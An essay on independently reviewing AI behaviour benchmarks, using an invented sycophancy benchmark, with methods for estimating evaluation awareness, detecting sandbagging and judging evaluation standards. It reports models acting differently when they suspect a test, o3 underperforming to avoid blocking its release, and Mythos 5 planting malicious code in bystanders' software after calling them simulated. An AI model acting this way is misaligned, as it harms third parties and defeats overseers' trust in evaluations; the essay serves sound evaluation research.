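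Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports evidence connecting awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator examined the model's internal activity in each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. Transcripts that scored 6 or more were counted. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is sound, because a judge that links awareness to a choice has not shown that the model would have chosen differently without it, and the choice could be as minor as the wording of a refusal.

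### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in a set of security tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Comparing scores from the two generations cannot settle this, because either one would produce the same improvement. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary how much a single model suspects it is being tested and keep everything else the same.

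Some experiments of this kind have found large effects. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reported that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a task that tempts agents to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small, with a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

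Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a different pattern at OpenAI. They compared agents' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, focusing on long tasks in which the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. Telling the models they were being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling them the correct objective substantially raised their success rates, and telling them a wrong one lowered them.

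The two experiments are less contradictory than they seem. The line that peralice added both announces a test and states that the benchmark measures behaviour, so it may have worked in the same way as naming the correct objective. If so, model A's behaviour in the 400 conversations may depend on what it infers they test. It may correct more users than usual if it infers that they test honesty, and fewer if it infers that they test friendliness. In the latter case, its published score would make it look worse than it is.

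Awareness can also have no visible effect on behaviour. In another of OpenAI's tests, a model answers a survey and must then give a safety board an honest copy of its answers. During its ability training, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight in this test, but its rate of misbehaviour showed no significant net change.

### The 12% behind the score

Suppose that a reviewer reads A's reasoning and finds that it suspects a test in half of the 400 conversations. B shows no sign of suspicion in any of them. The reviewer divides the conversations according to A's suspicion and counts both models' endorsements:

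| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 conversations in which A suspects a test | 12 (6%) | 16 (8%) |
| 200 conversations in which it does not | 36 (18%) | 48 (24%) |
| All 400 | 48 (12%) | 64 (16%) |

Differences between the two groups of conversations could account for the whole gap between A's 6% and 18%, so the gap doesn't establish that A's true rate is 18% or that the published figure understates its sycophancy by a third. A did not suspect a test at random. The conversations that aroused its suspicion may be those about famous myths, in stiff wording, which any model can easily correct. B's results support this explanation. B endorsed three times as many beliefs in the second group as in the first, without stating any suspicion, so the second group seems more likely to elicit sycophancy.

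The second group may include conversations in which A suspected a test without writing it down. If so, A's rate without any suspicion could be higher than 18%. Real users' conversations also differ from the benchmark's in subject and length.

This comparison becomes useless as awareness approaches the level AISI reported. If A considered the possibility of a test in 96% of the conversations, only 16 would be left. Two endorsements in those 16 would give a rate of 12.5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 38%.

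### Changing the realism at random

A reviewer can learn more by changing how realistic the conversations are. A second version of each conversation keeps the same mistaken belief and degree of insistence but adds realistic features, chosen at random for each conversation, such as typing errors, an earlier exchange about something else, or a practical reason for asking. A then replies to both versions in separate sessions.

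Suppose that A suspects a test in 50% of the original versions and 10% of the realistic ones, and endorses 12% and 14% of the beliefs. If the added features affect endorsement only by reducing suspicion, the effect of suspicion is

(14 − 12)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 5 points.

That is much less than the 12 points between 6% and 18%. If the effect is the same in every conversation, A would endorse 12 + 0.5 × 5 = 14.5% of these beliefs with no suspicion at all.

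This estimate is imprecise. With one reply to each version and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 2-point rise has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the rise could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the effect of suspicion runs from about −3 to 13 points. The reviewer would need about 2,200 conversations to detect a true 2-point rise reliably, or fewer if they average several replies to each version.

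The division also assumes that the realistic features change A's answers only by changing its suspicion, and the reviewer should check this. A long earlier exchange, for example, might make A more agreeable whether or not it suspects a test. Assigning the features at random lets the reviewer estimate the effect of each one separately. If typing errors raise endorsements but leave suspicion unchanged, the reviewer should not attribute the rise to suspicion. The calculation will also overstate how much the features reduce suspicion if they stop A from mentioning a test but not from recognising one.

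### Using conversations from real use

The simplest way to make a test conversation realistic is to start from a real one. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies to actual ChatGPT conversations, a separate copy of the model labelled 5.1% of them as tests, close to the 5.4% for ordinary use. The monitors found stated awareness of being tested in 0.007% and metagaming in 0.08%, both slightly below the rates in real use.

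Agents are harder to test this way, because a replayed task needs files, websites and other tools that respond as they did the first time. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a collection of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

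A judge based on GPT-5.4 checked the result by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of each session and picking the one it judged to be real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. A more capable model might still notice differences that this judge missed.

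Real conversations only show how a model behaves in situations that users have already created, and they rarely include dangerous ones. A replay of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Testers have to construct situations to study such failures, and a constructed emergency is more likely to look like a test. A model may also recognise public chats from its training data.

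### When a model takes real people for simulated ones

Making a test more realistic does not guarantee that a model will treat it as real. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

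They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. A reviewer of the sycophancy benchmark should therefore keep the 12 endorsements that A gave while suspecting a test. A model that confirms a falsehood because "this is only a test" could reason the same way with a real patient. However, Hsu and Arnesen found that models can also fail more often in tests than in use. The 12 endorsements are therefore evidence that A can confirm falsehoods in this way, but not of how often it does so with real users.

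### Suppressing the internal signs of a test

Anthropic has tried a more direct approach by altering the model instead of the conversation. Researchers look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies tests, suppress it, and rerun the same items. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* included such experiments, both on scenarios designed to prompt misbehaviour and on longer audits. For Claude Mythos Preview, *Evaluation Awareness* reports internal signs of test awareness in about 29% of audit transcripts. Suppressing them made the model cooperate more with misuse but had only a limited effect on deception, so a single correction for awareness would not suit every behaviour.

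The method avoids the problem of unequal items because the model is given the same conversations each time. But the pattern may also represent other things, such as fiction or danger, and suppressing any part of a model's activity may disrupt its replies, so a control is essential. Suppose A's endorsement rate rises from 12% to 17% when researchers suppress the pattern linked to tests, and to 15% when they suppress unrelated patterns equally strongly. Then only 2 of the 5 points can be attributed to awareness of the test. That would be close to the 2.5 points from the realism experiment, and because the two methods have such different weaknesses, their agreement would be better evidence than either result alone.

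A null result is harder to interpret. If suppression leaves the rate at 12%, model A may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern. They should therefore check that suppression has reduced the model's ability to identify tests. Outside reviewers can rarely run these experiments on commercial models, because the experiments require access to the model's internal activity.

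### Deliberate underperformance

Ability tests raise the opposite worry, that a model might do badly on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. It matters most for dangerous abilities, where a developer may take a low score as evidence that a model is safe to release. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's trends report, states that models can sometimes underperform when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously.

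OpenAI's experiments with o3 fall between those two cases. The model learned that scoring above a certain level would block its release, but nobody told it to do badly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that misbehaviour in this test rose from 1.7% of samples late in ability training to 10.8% in the released model. They also ran a version in which scoring *below* the level would block release. A reviewer can use the same pair of conditions to look for sandbagging, because a model that does its best should score about the same in both.

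Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging. It also describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, so the finding is less reassuring where the monitoring depends on that reasoning. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten detection methods, using a game in which auditors try to identify the models that are underperforming. Reviewers can measure how many cases a method misses in such games because, unlike ordinary tests, they include models known to be sandbagging.

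## Independence, existing standards and the review report

Most checks on the sycophancy benchmark need material that only an interested party can supply. The benchmark's makers hold the judge's verdicts and any unpublished conversations, and model A's developer knows how many versions it tested. A reviewer who depends on them for material, and perhaps for money, needs an arrangement that keeps them from influencing the findings.

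### What makes a reviewer independent

A developer can pay for an honest review if it agrees in advance to a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result. But a reviewer who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient, so a public body or a fund that several developers pay into is a better source of funding.

The reviewer also needs the right to publish. Suppose A and B are equally sycophantic, and many reviewers compare them, each on a separate set of 400 conversations. A's developer allows publication only when a review finds a significant advantage for A, which happens by chance in one review out of 40. With a paired standard error of 1.74 points, the published gaps would average 4.1 points, about the same as the gap the developer announced. Even if every published review were honest, readers who saw only those reviews would wrongly conclude that A is less sycophantic. A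 contract can give the developer 30 days to point out factual errors and security risks, but should not give it a veto.

Ideally, the reviewer has no stake in the ranking. Many people who know the subject well do have one, such as the Cohere researchers who criticised Chatbot Arena and the makers of FIGS. Their findings can still be right, but a stake makes it more important that others can check the data, as LMArena did with the Cohere researchers' scores.

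For the sycophancy benchmark, the reviewer needs the conversations, every reply, the judge's instructions and verdicts, and the exact version of each model. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide for outside evaluators, recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the judge. It also warns that the same model can perform differently depending on which company runs it. A reviewer who tests A through a different provider from the developer's may therefore get a different score even if nobody has made a mistake.

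Reviewers can also bias a result by choosing the analysis after seeing the data. For example, the 4-point gap is significant in a paired test but not in an unpaired one. To prevent this, reviewers can *preregister* their work by writing down, before they receive the model, which tests they plan to run and how they will interpret the results.

### How psychologists review tests

The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) publishes a model for reviewing psychological tests. Under the 2013 version, two qualified reviewers assess a test independently, and a third person can settle their disagreements. The reviewers rate the test's rationale, materials, norms, reliability and validity separately, on a scale from inadequate to excellent. As a guide, internal consistency of .90 or more is excellent, and a correlation below .20 with the outcome the test should predict is inadequate.

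By those figures, Contreras's questionnaire for language models would get the top rating for consistency (at least .930 for every trait) and the bottom rating for predicting behaviour (.09). Because the ratings are separate, readers would see that the questionnaire predicts behaviour poorly despite its high consistency.

Other parts of the EFPA review model suit AI benchmarks less well. Norms are tables of how a reference population scores, and nobody has defined a population of language models. EFPA's reviewers also work mainly from the publisher's documents, which is reasonable when a new study would take months. A reviewer of an AI benchmark can rerun it in hours and should do so.

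Barrett (2018), in *The EFPA Test-Review Model*, makes the more basic objection that the model's statistics treat psychological attributes as quantities, like length, though nobody has shown that they are. Two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, but no comparable demonstration exists for anxiety. Barrett calls this a "methodological thought disorder", a phrase from the psychologist Joel Michell. A defender of the model could reply that a score can predict useful things even if the trait behind it is not a quantity.

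The objection affects how reviewers word their findings. They can report that B endorsed a third more mistakes than A (64 against 48), because the objection does not apply to counts. Calling B "a third more sycophantic" assumes that sycophancy has units, and no evidence in the benchmark supports that assumption. The counts are enough for a customer who wants a model that endorses fewer mistakes.

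*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at a similar system for AI. It lists 46 good practices, covering a benchmark's life from design to retirement, and scores 24 benchmarks against them. Quality varied widely. Most of the benchmarks did not report statistical significance, and their results were hard to replicate.

Such a checklist helps people build a benchmark, but a high total does not establish that the scores mean what the benchmark's makers claim. The sycophancy benchmark could earn marks for clear code, good documentation and a contact address even if it counts ignorance as sycophancy. In a simple average of 46 items, failing one completely lowers a benchmark's score by only about 2%. A reviewer should therefore treat any failure that undermines the makers' claim as decisive.

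### What current guidance covers

The main American guidance on benchmarks is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Its nine voluntary practices cover choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion report, AI 800-3, deals with the statistics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. AI 800-2 was apparently still a draft in early December, when a possibly incomplete list of updates from NIST showed no final version.

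The draft's advice on reporting applies directly to model A. It recommends that evaluators consider publishing item-by-item results and qualify their claims, and it describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The announcement that "A is less sycophantic" is unqualified. But the draft focuses on what models can do, and mentions only that many of its practices also suit other properties, such as robustness.

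The International Network's July 2026 guide, which builds on AI 800-2, is more explicit about this limit. The Network brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its guide tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, state what they have left out, measure components separately and check LLM judges against people. However, it excludes propensity evaluations, which include sycophancy benchmarks, and does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. An evaluator could therefore follow every step and still not know whether a score of 12% supports the developer's claim.

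Some of the guide's advice would be wrong for a behavioural test. The Network suggests measuring how much a model can do by adjusting prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items and reporting results only for the remaining 20–30%. If testers adjusted the instructions until A corrected more users, they would learn how well A can be made to behave, but most customers will use A without those instructions. The split would also leave only 80 to 120 of the 400 conversations for the reported score, and with 100 the standard error of A's score would double from 1.6 to 3.2 points. The guide also says that a test of typical performance must reflect how the model would perform in practice, which is the rule to follow for sycophancy.

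Neither body has announced guidance that would fill the gap. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network will next pay particular attention to the capabilities of AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) concerns uplift, or how much AI improves what people can do.

European guidance sets a more general standard. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which working groups led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, applies to companies that sign it. According to the Network's guide, it requires model evaluations to demonstrate three things:

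| Requirement | Usual meaning | A failure on the sycophancy benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The test was sound, so its results can be trusted for the conditions tested | The judge mistakes courtesy for endorsement |
| External validity | The results carry over to conditions outside the test | A corrects test users but not real ones |
| Reproducibility | Another team can repeat the test and get the same results | Nobody recorded which version of A was tested |

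Construct validity is not on this list, at least by name. A test can meet all three requirements and still not measure the trait it is named after. If B confirms more mistakes than A everywhere because it knows less, the result is sound, general and reproducible, but it is not evidence of sycophancy. The Code also had no settled method to prescribe, since NIST lists construct validity among the open questions in AI measurement.

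According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. A company is exempt if its model is already proven comparably safe to another, or if the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Companies must give evaluators adequate access, for example to the model's reasoning, its internal activity and versions with the fewest safety measures. But companies have to find the evaluators themselves, so an evaluator may still want to please the company. An ordinary sycophancy score may also fall outside systemic risk.

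NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), also a draft, takes a different approach by helping an organisation design an assessment around its own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The compliance news site Corporate Compliance Insights lists the framework's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate".

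A clinic choosing between A and B could use the framework by first writing down its goal, that patients should not leave a conversation believing something dangerous. It would then define what counts as a failure, collect suitable conversations about medicines and test both models. Finally, it would ask whether the results answer the original question and what they leave out. The framework suits a behavioural test well because the clinic decides in advance what it needs to know. But a clinic with different goals would build a different test, so the two clinics' results might not be comparable. Corporate Compliance Insights also warns organisations against treating the outcome as proof that a system has "passed".

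### Criticisms of the NIST draft

NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so the known criticisms are those that commenters released themselves.

The Box Commons, a little-known group that promotes credentials for AI agents, wrote the comment closest to behavioural testing. Its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argues that an agent can pass every test of capability and security and still behave unsafely, for example by handling a user in crisis badly or exceeding its authority. The group wants NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate goal of evaluation. It also points out that the draft gives no advice on when to repeat a test or on how to use results for certification, which needs pass marks and independent evaluators. The group stands to benefit from such guidance, but the gaps are real. NIST could fairly answer that it deliberately limited the draft to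 one type of evaluation and expects to write guidelines for others.

The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) has 18 signatories, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA). The alliance had tried out the draft guidance by testing whether language models steer homebuyers of different races towards different houses. It concluded that the most important decisions are made at the start, when defining what to measure, and that without guidance on civil rights even a well-run test can miss discrimination. The signatories want tests of *disparate treatment*, where identical requests get different answers depending on a person's group, and of *disparate impact*, where outcomes differ between groups.

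A sycophancy score can hide both problems. Model A might endorse 6% of mistakes by users with one kind of name and 18% by users with another, and still score 12% overall. A reviewer can check for this by rerunning the same conversations with only the names changed.

In the alliance's trial, people who read the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The evaluators also realised that the company behind a judge model could withdraw it at any time, which would break the test. The makers of the sycophancy benchmark can prepare for this by saving every reply, so that a new judge can mark the old replies before it marks any new ones.

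The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* objects that average scores treat all failures alike. On the sycophancy benchmark, confirming a wrong release date for a film counts as much as confirming a dangerous dose of a medicine. The comment recommends reporting the worst outcomes and how severe the failures are. It also considers transcripts necessary for judging safety, whereas the NIST draft treats releasing them as optional. Transcripts from a customer service benchmark showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores could not have shown.

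The housing letter also asks for advice on what to do when a test finds that a system is harmful or unfit for its purpose. A review needs a similar rule for when it finds that the benchmark itself is harmful or unfit.

### Publishing items and getting access

Publishing the conversations would let anyone check them for mistakes, but it would also let developers train on them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), favours openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous material and for test items that could leak into training data. It suggests that impartial third parties keep some items back, but notes that only withholding a large proportion reduces the risk substantially, because developers can use published items to generate similar training data.

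When most of a benchmark's items are hidden, readers have to trust its makers. An independent reviewer can replace some of that trust with evidence by reading a random sample. If the makers hide 400 conversations and the reviewer finds no faults in 100 of them, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than about ten of the 400 are faulty. The reviewer can report this without revealing any of the conversations. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer. A developer may need details of a weakness to repair it, but not the hidden conversations.

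Access to the models is harder to arrange. Academics usually test commercial models through the developer's paid service, where the developer can change the model, limit requests or close the account. They also rarely see the model's full reasoning or internal activity. Many therefore study smaller models they can run themselves, as Kumar did with the translated bias tests. As a result, the best independent evidence is often about models that few customers use.

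According to UK AISI's account of the Network's work, INESIA, the French evaluation institute, advises that when time or access is short, evaluators should first establish which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. For example, if a customer will use A only in English, the reviewer can skip the Hindi conversations and spend the effort on new English ones.

### A one-page review

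At a minimum, ISED wants evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. For the invented benchmark, a review could begin like this:

*This review examines whether the sycophancy benchmark supports the statement that "A is less sycophantic" than B. A university team carried it out for a fixed fee from a consumer organisation and has no financial ties to either developer. The benchmark's makers supplied all conversations, replies and verdicts. A's developer did not say how many versions of A it had tested. The findings apply only to the versions of A and B on sale at the time of testing.*

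The main part covers each claim separately. The figures come from the earlier examples, except for the number of conversations in the test of withdrawn answers (200), which is added here.

| Claim | Evidence found | Remaining doubt | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scored lower than B on these items | The judge flagged 48 of A's 400 replies and 64 of B's | The judge may make more mistakes on one model than on the other | "On 400 public conversations, the judge flagged 12% of A's replies and 16% of B's." |
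| A endorses fewer mistakes than B in similar conversations | On 200 new conversations, A endorsed 21% and B 17% | The new gap could be chance, and so could part of A's decline | "A's lead on the public conversations did not recur on new ones." |
| A is less sycophantic than B | On the 360 claims both models know, A endorsed 10% and B 8%. A withdrew 30% of its correct answers and B 18% | The gap between 10% and 8% could be chance, and nobody tested for undue praise | None. The developer should withdraw the claim |
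| A is more sycophantic in Hindi than in English | A scored 17% in Hindi and 12% in English | The judge's extra false alarms in Hindi could explain almost all of the rise | "The Hindi and English scores are not yet comparable." |
| A corrects real users more often than B | No records of real use | Nobody has tested the claim | None |

The first claim describes only what the judge did with 800 replies. It would remain true even if A had trained on the conversations or the judge had mistaken politeness for endorsement, because it is not about sycophancy or any other conversation. The third claim attributes a general tendency to A based on the same numbers, and the other evidence in the table does not support it.

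B withdrew fewer correct answers than A, and with 200 conversations the 12-point gap is unlikely to be chance. But withdrawing correct answers is only one form of sycophancy, and the evidence on agreement with errors is inconclusive, so it would also be wrong to conclude that B is less sycophantic than A. The reviewer could permit B's developer to write that B withdrew correct answers less often in that test.

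The reviewer should not combine the rows into a grade. Customers could not tell from an overall mark of three out of five which sentences to believe, and A's developer could advertise the mark without mentioning the claim that failed. The contract can also require developers to quote the permitted sentences in full. A's developer would mislead readers if it quoted "The judge flagged 12% of A's replies" but left out that the lead had disappeared on new conversations.

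### When to restrict, reject or retire a benchmark

Reviewers should *restrict* a benchmark when it supports a narrower claim than its name or its users suggest. They should *reject* it as evidence when they cannot find any useful claim that it supports. For example, if the judge flagged A's replies mainly for their tone, neither the scores nor the order of the models would be informative, even for a narrower claim. Reviewers should also reject a benchmark if its makers refuse them access to the replies, until the makers release them, because reviewers cannot tell a sound score from a faulty one without the replies.

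A sound benchmark can also become less useful after its release. Its makers should retire it when developers have trained on it or when it no longer distinguishes between the best models. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because models had been trained on the answers. The scores of models that predate the benchmark may still be valid.

Makers should set the conditions for retiring a test in advance, so that they aren't tempted to keep a popular one going. For the sycophancy benchmark, they could stop using the public conversations in rankings once models from two developers do significantly worse on hidden conversations than on public ones, after allowing for differences in difficulty. So far only A has done significantly worse on the hidden conversations, which is a reason to distrust A's public score but not yet everyone's.

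The right decision for now is to restrict the benchmark. Its makers should rename it a test of agreement with users' factual errors in short English conversations, add hidden conversations, and publish both scores for every model. If they later retire the 400 public conversations, developers can still use them to find and fix mistakes in their own models.
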